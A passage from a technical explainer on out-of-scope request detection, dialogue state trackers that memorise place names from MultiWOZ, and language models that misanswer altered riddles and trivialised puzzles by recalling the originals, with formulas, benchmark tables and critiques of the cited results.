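where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of intent $k$ and $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. (Strictly, the energy is $-S$.) The two sets score 2.4 and 7.4, so a threshold of 5 would reject one and accept the other. This assumes that familiar requests produce higher logits overall. In the earlier keyword example, the order and the price question both had logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, so both get an energy score of 4.1. Li and colleagues tested this score as well, and for CLINC150 and Banking77 it too placed hard negatives much closer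 to supported requests than ordinary out-of-scope ones.

A detector called DOC gives every intent its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-f_k})$, where $f_k$ is the intent's logit, so all of the probabilities can be low at once. But it assumes that each intent's classifier has learned what doesn't belong to it. If a classifier gives an unsupported request a logit of 4, the request still gets a probability of 98% for that intent.

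Distance-based detectors look at the vector that the encoder computes from the request, before any label gets a score. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a small encoder with 22 million parameters and give each intent two centres, because people can phrase the same request in very different ways. The distance from a vector $e$ to a centre $c$ is

$$d(e,c)=\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{(e_j-c_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}},$$

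where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the cluster's training examples along dimension $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A difference therefore counts for less along a dimension in which the examples already vary a lot. Each centre has a radius $r=\mu+\lambda s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its examples' distances and $\lambda$ sets how generous the boundary is. The detector rejects a request if $d/r$ exceeds 1 for every centre.

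Suppose the centre is (0, 0), the variances are 1 and 4, and the radius is 2. The vector (3, 0) has a distance of 3, so $d/r$ is 1.5 and it falls outside. The vector (0, 3) has a distance of 1.5, so $d/r$ is 0.75 and the detector accepts it. The method assumes that each intent occupies compact regions and that unsupported requests fall outside them. A price question whose vector lies among those of the delivery orders falls inside, so the detector accepts it.

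Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the assumption about shape. They store the training vectors and measure the distance to the $m$-th closest one:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-z_{(m)}\rVert,$$

where $z$ is the request's vector, and a large distance means rejection. A relative called the local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the request's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Both still assume that an unsupported request has few close neighbours, and a near one may have many.

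*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) lists results for these families on the same datasets. The table gives F1 scores for the unsupported class when the classifier trains on 75% of the intents and the rest count as unsupported. ADB is a distance-based detector that learns the radius around each intent's centre.

| Detector | CLINC150 | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 63.9% | 46.1% |
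| Separate probability for each intent (DOC) | 83.9% | 63.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Learned boundary around each centre (ADB) | 84.9% | 67.3% |

All four do much worse on Banking77, where the unsupported requests concern the same bank as the supported ones. Scores also vary widely between datasets. With a quarter of the intents known, LOF scored 92.0% on CLINC150 but 7.1% on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

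The newest systems have much better reported results on Banking77, but these should be discounted somewhat. Rashwan and colleagues report 91.2% for their two-encoder detector, but their Banking77 test also included CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests, which outnumber the roughly 770 near ones and are far easier to detect. Xu and colleagues report 86.5%, but their system's F1 on the supported intents was only 70.3%, compared with 86.4% for ADB. The two papers give identical figures for ADB and several other older methods even though they divided the data differently, so both teams probably took those figures from a shared benchmark instead of rerunning the methods on their own tests.

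Language models supply another score, the likelihood ratio. A developer trains a copy of the model on in-scope text and computes

$$\log p_{\text{trained}}(x)-\log p_{\text{original}}(x),$$

on the assumption that training raises the probability of in-scope text more than that of other text. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this with two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unsupported inputs. With newsgroup posts as the supported domain and film reviews or other far texts as the unsupported one, the method wrongly flagged less than 2% of the supported texts. On CLINC150 it flagged 56% with the smaller model and 64% with the larger. Training on "send a package" presumably also raises the probability of other sentences about packages.

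Their own detector, which tracks the features that become active from one layer of the model to the next, flagged 83% and 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that CLINC150's intents are narrower than the features the method can distinguish. They also found questionable labels on near cases in another dataset. A news story about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss was labeled science and technology, but it reads like business news, so a detector that accepts it as business has arguably made no mistake.

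### Training on examples of what to reject

A classifier with an extra class needs examples for it, and real ones are expensive. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, used two cheap substitutes. They took sentences from public collections of questions and reviews, and they made synthetic outliers by mixing the vectors of two requests with different intents:

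$$h^{\text{out}}=\theta h_\beta+(1-\theta)h_\alpha,\qquad 0<\theta<1.$$

With $h_\alpha=(4,0)$, $h_\beta=(0,4)$ and $\theta=0.25$, the outlier is (3, 1), which is fairly close to the first request. The classifier then trains on the $K$ intents plus one outlier class by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{c_i}(h_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of training vectors and $c_i$ is the correct one of the $K+1$ labels for the vector $h_i$. No threshold is necessary, because the outlier class competes with the intents directly.

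| Outliers in training | F1 for unsupported requests, 25% of CLINC150's intents known | Same, 75% known |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from public collections | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Synthetic mixtures | 87.8% | 80.4% |
| Both | 92.4% | 86.3% |

The mixtures worked much better, probably because they lie near the boundaries that the classifier has to learn. But accuracy on Banking77 dropped sharply when each training batch included 5,000 of them instead of a few hundred, and Zhan and colleagues suspect that some of the mixtures landed inside supported intents. The method also assumes that unsupported requests lie between the supported ones. A question about the price of a delivery may lie right beside orders to send a package, rather than between those orders and requests to track one. Mixtures would rarely fall there, and an outlier label there would also lead the classifier to reject genuine orders.

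Training on hard negatives written as text addresses this more directly. In Li and colleagues' tests on Banking77, the AUROC for telling supported requests from hard negatives was 0.810 without any outlier training, 0.874 after training on ordinary out-of-scope requests, and 0.996 after training on hard negatives. The last figure is inflated, because the same generator produced the training and test questions, which probably share its patterns. Training on hard negatives alone also wasn't always enough. On HWU64 it barely improved the detection of ordinary out-of-scope requests (from 0.921 to 0.924), while training on both kinds gave 0.961 for ordinary requests and 0.986 for hard negatives.

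### A prompted language model in place of a classifier

A language model can read the list of intents in its prompt and answer that none fits, without any training examples. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared this approach with trained classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received only the intent names and an out-of-scope option. The trained classifiers were RoBERTa, which was trained on the full training sets, and a much simpler classifier that used weighted counts of words and word pairs (TF-IDF).

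| Measure | Word counts | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, accuracy | 95.2% | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| CLINC150, accuracy on all requests | 80.9% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| CLINC150, supported requests only | 90.7% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests caught | 36.4% | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| CLINC150, F1 for out-of-scope requests | 51.7% | 73.0% | 85.0% |

On ATIS, a narrow set of air-travel questions with thousands of training examples, even a classifier based on word counts beat Claude. This was partly because ATIS has odd combined labels, such as one for a flight plus its fare, and Claude often answered with sensible combinations that weren't on the list. On CLINC150, the overall difference between RoBERTa and Claude was not statistically significant.

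The tie results from two large differences that cancel out. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa only 58.1%. RoBERTa's result is no better than the 59.2% that BERT reached in 2019 with an extra class and the same number of out-of-scope training examples, so the gain comes from changing the kind of system, not from seven years of progress with the old kind. On supported requests, Claude's accuracy was 6.8 points lower than RoBERTa's, though Rodrigues and Vas describe the two as comparable. The F1 scores imply that about 84% of Claude's rejections were correct, against 98% of RoBERTa's, which means that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about 11. Most of Claude's other errors on supported requests were wrong intents.

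Which system makes fewer errors therefore depends on how often users ask for something unsupported. If $u$ is that share, Claude comes out ahead when

$$0.275\,u>0.068\,(1-u),$$

which means when $u$ is above about 20%. In the test it was 18%. If acting on an unsupported request costs more than misunderstanding a supported one, the language model becomes worthwhile at a lower share.

For the schema-swap test, Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each. RoBERTa, trained only on the first app, scored 96.8% there but could only score 0% on the second, since it had no labels for that app's intents. Claude was given each app's list of intents and scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second. A developer would retrain RoBERTa before using it in a new app, but Claude needed no retraining or labelled examples. With five examples per intent, a simple nearest-neighbour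 classifier reached only 64.2% on the whole of CLINC150.

In the noise test, a synthetic voice read 120 requests aloud. Rodrigues and Vas added white noise, transcribed the result with a small version of Whisper, and classified the transcripts. They compared Claude only with the word-count classifier, so the test doesn't show how RoBERTa would have performed.

| Noise level | Word counts | Claude Haiku |
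|---|---|---|
| none | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| 10 decibels quieter than the speech | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| 5 decibels quieter | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| as loud as the speech | 80.0% | 92.5% |

At the loudest noise level, Whisper's word error rate was 28.9%. Claude's lead was 12.5 points at that level, up from 5.8 on clean speech, so a little over half of it comes from better resistance to errors in the transcript.

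Claude was also much slower, with a median of 981 milliseconds per request, and one request in twenty took more than 1,787. RoBERTa was about 400 times faster, at 2.4 milliseconds, and the word-count classifier took less than 0.1. Rodrigues and Vas use 500 milliseconds as the limit for a natural conversation, and Claude's median exceeded that before the assistant had begun to compose a reply. Claude cost 25 cents per 1,000 requests, while a classifier on the developer's own machine costs almost nothing per request. Rodrigues and Vas recommend a trained classifier for a stable list of intents with plenty of examples, and a language model where the list keeps changing or where missing an out-of-scope request would be dangerous. They tested only one language model, without examples in the prompt. A larger one might be more accurate but would probably be slower.

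### Long lists, broad labels and routing

Language models don't always reject out-of-scope questions. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested seven models on questions from real shops' chatbots and similar services. The best, Mistral Large, caught 64% of the out-of-scope questions on average. On questions from a product forum, no model caught more than 27%.

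To find out why, they wrote requests for 20 narrow shopping intents, such as finding a laptop below a certain price, and merged up to five of these into broader labels. They also varied how many labels the model could choose from. As the labels grew broader and more numerous, models rejected unsupported requests less reliably, and the language models got worse by more than a small trained classifier did. Broader labels hardly affected the language models' accuracy on supported requests, so a developer who measured only that would miss the problem. A request that the shop can't handle is easier to fit under a broad label like "product recommendation". CLINC150's labels are numerous but narrow, which may have helped Claude Haiku in the later study.

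Because language models are slow, Arora and colleagues also tried sending them only the doubtful requests. A small classifier processes each request up to 20 times, with a random part of the network switched off each time. If the runs disagree on the intent, the request goes to the language model. With Claude 3 Haiku, this took 55% as long as using the language model alone, and the F1 score was 2 points lower on test questions that resembled the classifier's training data. On the forum questions, which didn't resemble it, the combination scored 48.5%, barely above the classifier's 45.9% and well below the language model's 61.9%. The classifier's runs often agreed on a wrong intent for those questions, so the language model never received them.

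Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use a different measure of doubt. They test how well a combination of stored typical vectors reproduces the new request's vector, and if the error is above a threshold, they send the request to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Llama receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or rejects the request. They trained it on five requests per intent and used each request twice, once with the classifier's three most likely intents and the right answer, and once with three wrong intents, where the right answer was to reject.

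That training mattered more than the routing. On 6,492 real requests to a system already in use, overall F1 fell as the untrained Llama received more requests, from 83.1% with little routing to 74.8% when it handled everything. With the trained version, F1 stayed between 85.0% and 85.7% at every level of routing. When it handled all requests, the trained version caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 40.3% before training, but only about half of its rejections were correct.

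The language model can catch an out-of-scope request only if the router passes it on. For a shop selling fitness supplements, Zaera and colleagues found that the router passed on 70% of these requests at its strictest setting and 96% at its most generous. At the strictest setting, the classifier therefore matched the other 30% to an intent without the language model checking them.

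## A booking assistant that memorised the place names in its training data

An assistant that has picked the right intent can still fill in the wrong details, even when the user types them clearly. In *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) gave a trained booking model the sentence "i want to go to new york", and it recorded the destination as Cambridge. For Dublin it recorded Ely, and for a train at 17:41 it recorded 17:43. The researchers had replaced the values in the original test sentences, and the model recorded the original values instead of the new ones. On the unaltered test, the same model had scored close to the best results of its time.

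### How a two-turn booking is scored

Dialogue state tracking means updating the record of slot values after each turn. The usual score is joint goal accuracy:

$$\text{joint goal accuracy}=\frac{\text{turns after which every slot is right}}{\text{all turns}}.$$

A missing value makes the turn wrong, and so does an extra one. In this invented example, the tracker makes a single mistake.

| User's turn | Correct state | Tracker's state |
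|---|---|---|
| "I need a train to Norwich on Wednesday." | to Norwich, Wednesday | to Cambridge, Wednesday |
| "I'll be leaving from Ely, after 9:15." | to Norwich, Wednesday, from Ely, after 9:15 | to Cambridge, Wednesday, from Ely, after 9:15 |

Four of the six values are right, but the joint goal accuracy is 0%, because the wrong destination carries over to the second turn. If the tracker had got only the departure time wrong, the score would be 50%. A tracker with an independent 95% chance of filling each slot correctly gets every slot right in a ten-slot booking only 60% of the time. Requiring every slot to be right suits a booking, since a ticket to the wrong city is useless. But a developer can't tell from a score of 55% which slots went wrong, or why.

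### Half of the trains go to Cambridge

Much of the research on this task uses MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and other services around Cambridge, England. Two crowd workers wrote each conversation, one as a user with an assigned goal and the other as the assistant, who also recorded the slot values.

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the conversations about train travel, although there are 13 possible destinations. The test conversations have a similar bias and reuse the same names. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, checked seven slots for places and venues and found that 95.6% to 99.5% of the test values also occur in the training data.

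A tracker can therefore score well on the test without reading names carefully. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the user had given only a day, Wednesday. A tracker called SimpleTOD recorded the day but also added Cambridge as the destination, although nobody had mentioned Cambridge.

To measure the effect, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test conversations with names that never occur in the training data. The joint goal accuracy of DST-BART, a tracker built on a pretrained text generator, fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. The paper calls this a 29% drop, but it is 29 percentage points, so the tracker lost more than half of its score. (The paper gives 56.0% as the result on version 2.1 of MultiWOZ, but elsewhere it lists 57.9% for that version and 56.0% for version 2.2. The true drop may be nearer 31 points.)

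Faulty labels also keep scores on MultiWOZ low. When the assistant suggested a museum, for instance, some crowd workers recorded its name and others didn't. Making the labels consistent raised DST-BART's score from 56.0% to 67.4%. But faulty labels can't explain the drop, because replacing the names left the inconsistencies unchanged.

### Familiar requests in new combinations

Swapping names tests whether a tracker uses the value in its input, but it leaves the rest of the user's sentence unchanged. *CoCo* changes what the user asks for. In MultiWOZ, people who give the number of diners usually also give the day or time, but hardly ever the type of food. The dataset therefore contains very few requests like "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people", even though such requests are ordinary.

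The method produces a new version of a user's turn as follows:

1. Take the slot values that the user gave in that turn, then drop some, change others and add new slots.
2. Have a language model write a sentence that expresses the new values and follows on from the assistant's last message.
3. Discard the sentence if it leaves out a value or if a classifier detects a slot that shouldn't be there.

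Reviewers judged that 96% to 99% of the altered sentences matched their labels, compared with 85% of the original ones, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the results.

Rewording the users' sentences without changing their content lowered the scores of three trackers by at most 2 points. Replacing the values with ones from outside MultiWOZ lowered them by roughly 20. With both new values and rare combinations, TRADE fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, and TripPy, the most robust of the three, fell from 61.3% to 35.5%. TRADE's score could not have fallen much further, since 13.8 of the remaining 18.6 points came from turns in which the user gave no new values, and *CoCo* does not change those turns.

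The altered conversations also contain new names, so these totals mix two causes. A better comparison is between versions that draw on the same names but combine slots in common, mixed or rare ways. Scores fell steadily as the combinations became rarer, so the trackers had also learned which requests tend to occur together. Changes to existing values hurt TRADE more than added slots did. Its score rose from 26.2% to 34.1% without the changed values, but only to 30.4% without the added slots. Added slots hurt TripPy more. Its score rose from 42.3% to 48.3% without the changed values and to 50.4% without the added slots. These figures don't fully separate the two causes, since an added slot can also introduce a new name.

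### The same conversations spoken aloud

The speech-aware track of DSTC11, a research competition, used spoken dialogues with new names. Its organisers, Soltau and colleagues at Google, drew cities from a list of 12,655 in the United States, replaced hotel and restaurant names, and shifted the times. About 30% of the slots take open-ended values such as names, and about 10% take times, according to *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn in spoken dialogues?* (2023). The other slots kept their values, but a turn counts as wrong if even one name in it is wrong.

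A synthesiser then read the users' turns aloud. Crowd workers recorded them too, once word for word and once in their own words. The table shows joint goal accuracy for D3ST, a tracker that Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*. The small version has about 220 million parameters and the large one 11 billion. All three trackers learned from written text. The last column shows the large version after training on about 100 times as much data, with many different names.

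| Test input | Small | Large | Large, varied names in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, written | 54.2% | 57.8% | not given |
| New names, written | 22.0% | 43.1% | 52.8% |
| New names, synthetic voice | 19.2% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| New names, read by people | 17.1% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| New names, people's own wording | 17.0% | 21.8% | 26.1% |

The second row involves no speech, so the drop from the first row comes from the new values alone. The drop is 32.2 points for the small tracker and 14.7 for the large one. Replacing text with human readers lowers the small tracker's score by only 4.9 more points and the large one's by 19.5, of which 15.8 already appear with the synthetic voice. The small tracker had already failed most of these turns in text, so speech could cause few more failures, and its smaller drop doesn't show that it handles recognition errors better. The large tracker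 with varied training handles written names best but loses the most with speech, 24.9 points.

The two losses can't just be added together, because unfamiliar names are also harder to recognise. The recogniser transcribed "moxee" as "marcy" and "kinbrae" as "kinbray". To measure how much speech lowers scores when the names are familiar, Soltau and colleagues ran another tracker on the original conversations. It scored 58.1% on text and 47.2% on transcripts of speech, and training it on transcripts raised the second score to 56.0%. They call this recovery misleading. A tracker that has learned the name "Cambridge" can correct a garbled version of it, but this doesn't help with a town that wasn't in its training data. With the new names, training on transcripts raised the large tracker's score only from 27.9% to 31.8% on speech read aloud by people.

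Six teams entered 11 systems in the competition, and the best reached 37.9%. In a real booking, a memorised name may be worse than a misspelt one, because a program that checks the timetable would probably reject "kinbray" but accept "Cambridge", which has a station.

### Varied names, copying and slot descriptions

The most direct remedy is to vary the names in the training data so that memorising them no longer helps. Song, Zang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking*, made 32 copies of each training example that contained a slot value and replaced about half of the values with random strings of letters. On MultiWOZ, the F1 score for unseen values rose from 44.1% to 88.5%, while the score for familiar values fell from 90.8% to 90.3%. The result for unseen values somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unseen test values were also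 random strings. Soltau and colleagues used real names, with separate lists for training and testing, and still raised the small tracker's score from 22.0% to 41.6% on text. With human readers, the score rose only from 17.1% to 23.6%.

Varying the combinations of requests helps in the same way. When Li, Yavuz and colleagues added *CoCo* conversations to the training data, TripPy's score on the hardest altered test rose from 35.5% to 56.2%. Its score on the original test also rose slightly.

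A second remedy is to have the tracker copy values from the conversation by marking where they start and end, so that it can't invent a destination. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, scrambled the letters of names in the test, turning "cambridge" into "mbadgceir". Every name given by TripPy, a copying tracker, occurred in the conversation, compared with 75.4% of those from a tracker that generates its answers. But TripPy got both the original and the scrambled version of a turn right only 16.5% of the time, against 9.8% for the generating tracker. Song and colleagues' tracker also copied values, and before they changed its training, its F1 score more than halved on unseen values.

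Copying fails because the tracker still has to detect that a name is present. Cho and colleagues examined 100 scrambled cases per tracker that an early version had got right and the final version got wrong. In more than 80% of TripPy's cases, the final version left the slot empty. Longer training had improved its score on the ordinary test but made it worse at detecting strange names. An empty slot is at least a safer error, since the assistant can ask for the destination. Another drawback of copying is that TripPy handled reworded sentences and hesitations such as "uh" less well than the generating tracker did.

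D3ST uses a third remedy, describing each slot in ordinary language. The tracker receives a numbered list with entries like "whether the hotel has internet" instead of abbreviations such as "hotel-internet", and it answers with the number and the value. D3ST shuffles the numbers for every training example, so the tracker has to use the descriptions. On a dataset whose test includes services absent from training, the large version scored 86.4% with descriptions, 79.7% with abbreviations and 64.8% with scrambled abbreviations. On MultiWOZ 2.4, where training and testing use the same slots, the large version could do almost as well by memorising meaningless labels, with corresponding scores of 75.9%, 75.4% and 73.6%.

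Descriptions help a tracker handle new slots, but they don't stop it from memorising values. The small D3ST also had descriptions, and it still lost 32 points when the names changed.

### Language models that may have seen the test

Newer and larger language models can also memorise MultiWOZ when developers train them on it. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) warns that training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly on the dataset easily leads it to memorise rather than generalise. In *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 1,000 MultiWOZ conversations often reproduced users' original preferences, such as price range or food, when these were hidden and it had to fill them in. A model trained on synthetic conversations reproduced them far less often, at a rate close to that of a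 GPT-3.5 model with no such training. With real customers' data, memorisation would also be a privacy problem.

Researchers have also used speech models for this task. In *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs*, Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues (2025) reached 42.17% on SpokenWOZ, a separate collection of spoken dialogues, using a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Fuzzy matching of the output, which tolerates small spelling differences, greatly improved the results for names. *AVERT* (2026) leaves the tracker unchanged and adds a second model that compares each name in the state with the audio. In principle, this could catch a wrong name such as Cambridge whether the tracker had memorised it or misheard the speaker.

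Data contamination also makes a high score on MultiWOZ harder to interpret. Finch, Josyula and Choi (2025), in *Generative Induction of Dialogue Task Schemas with Streaming Refinement and Simulated Interactions*, asked models to list the dataset's slots without showing them any conversations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed every slot correctly, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an F1 score of 45.9%. This suggests that the models had seen the slot list, which many papers describe, but doesn't show that they had seen the test conversations.

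Researchers may have given OpenAI the test data themselves. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models. They found that 90 had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed, and that this had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. Finch and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the MultiWOZ 2.4 test set had leaked, but it is not known whether OpenAI trained on it.

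Researchers have found little leakage where they can search the training data. *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024) searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model, and found at most 42 of MultiWOZ's 71,522 labelled turns, or less than 0.06%. But it notes that no available language model can be verified as free of such contamination.

New names offer some protection against memorisation, since a model that has memorised a test conversation about Cambridge gains nothing from it when the user asks for New York. This protection fades once the altered test is public, and the DSTC11 versions have been available since 2022. To check whether a current model uses the names the user gives, a developer would do better to draw a fresh set for each test.

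## Questions that look like familiar ones but need a different answer

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A language model that has memorised the riddle may still answer that Friday is the horse, much as the booking tracker recorded Cambridge for a user who asked for New York.

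Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading gives the answer. In the cowboy riddle they actually tested, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. In another original riddle, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining; in the altered version, they have three umbrellas. Nine language models answered every question ten times without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people each answered six of the questions on paper, with no time limit.

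The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question. People's most common error on the originals was reading them too literally, at 57.6% of their errors.

The grading was lenient, since it accepted any answer that made logical sense. A model could say that the horse was called Sunday and still get credit if the cowboy left on a Monday. People's and models' scores on the original riddles measure different abilities, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably read many of the originals in training. The scores on the altered riddles are easier to compare, because neither group is likely to have seen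 them.

### Models that can recite the original

To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, and 60% left mostly a stock ending like "How is that possible?", which a model could guess without knowing the riddle. All nine models could recite a well-known riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were others that none of them could recite.

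When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. A rise of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered riddle. For a model with an 85% chance of solving the original and a 50% chance of solving the altered version, that rise would change the chances to about 89% and 43%. The analysis accounted for differences in models' overall ability and riddles' difficulty, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

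| Model | Originals recited almost exactly | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Memorisation doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many of the altered ones, slightly more than people did. A developer who tested only the originals would have ranked Opus first of the nine models, but it did worst on the altered riddles. Qwen3.5 recited almost nothing but still missed half of the altered riddles. It paraphrased many of the originals closely, which suggests that a model can learn a riddle's answer without memorising its exact wording.

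### Puzzles made trivial, and the same logic in a new setting

A model that fails a puzzle altered to make it easier may be repeating the original answer, or it may be unable to solve even the easier version. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one of their 97 puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

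They can't. If a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, the counts change as follows:

$$(p,\,y,\,m)\to(p-1,\,y-1,\,m+2).$$

Adding 2 and subtracting 1 have the same effect on the remainder after division by 3, so each meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount. They start out different (1, 0 and 2), so they stay different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would be zero, so their remainders would be equal.

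The trivialised version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them become maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that an all-maroon island was possible, but it used the method for the original puzzle. It calculated a remainder, found that this didn't rule out the outcome, and concluded that the outcome was possible. That doesn't follow, because the remainder doesn't show that a sequence of meetings leading there exists.

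All ten models in the main test did worse on the trivialised puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. For 64 of the trivialised puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. The table gives accuracy on these 64 puzzles.

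| Model | Original | Trivialised | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Mean of nine models | 68% | 52% | 62% |

Every model did better in the new setting, although the problem was no easier. On average, the new setting recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the models lost when the puzzles became trivial, so that share of the drop is probably due to memory of the original wording. The rest could come from real difficulty with the easy problem, but it could also come from memory, since football fans who convert each other still resemble the chameleons.

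*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. In one classic, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

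One of them explicitly reinterpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", treating the odd wording as a mistake. Correcting apparent mistakes is sensible for a voice agent, whose transcripts contain misheard words, but here it replaced the question with the famous one. The variant is also clumsily worded, so it is weaker evidence than another in which lions have gone three days without food. In the classic version, they have gone three years and are dead. One model answered that they would also be dead or extremely weak after three days.

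A model can also fail when only the numbers in a question change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is his sister too. In 60 trials with each set of numbers, an early version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set and almost never with another. Models could do the arithmetic, since they reliably answered how many girls there were in total, which is also $M+1$. The question has no famous wrong answer, so memorised answers can't account for all errors on altered questions.

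### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. Later versions of the question often put the car wash 100 metres away. The question resembles many everyday ones in which distance alone decides between walking and driving, though it isn't an altered riddle.

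Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the purpose of the trip each affect the answer. They gave the question to seven open models, added the word "Final:", and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the log-odds of walking:

$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking. The test covered 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using several wordings. A second test did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The table shows the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model's score favoured driving.

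| Model | Score, coffee | Score, car wash | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing walking are about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip makes walking much less likely, but not nearly enough to change the answer. These measured values show the same pattern as the invented ones in the earlier odds example.

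If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve has almost the same shape as the coffee curve and lies below it by a roughly constant amount:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta,$$

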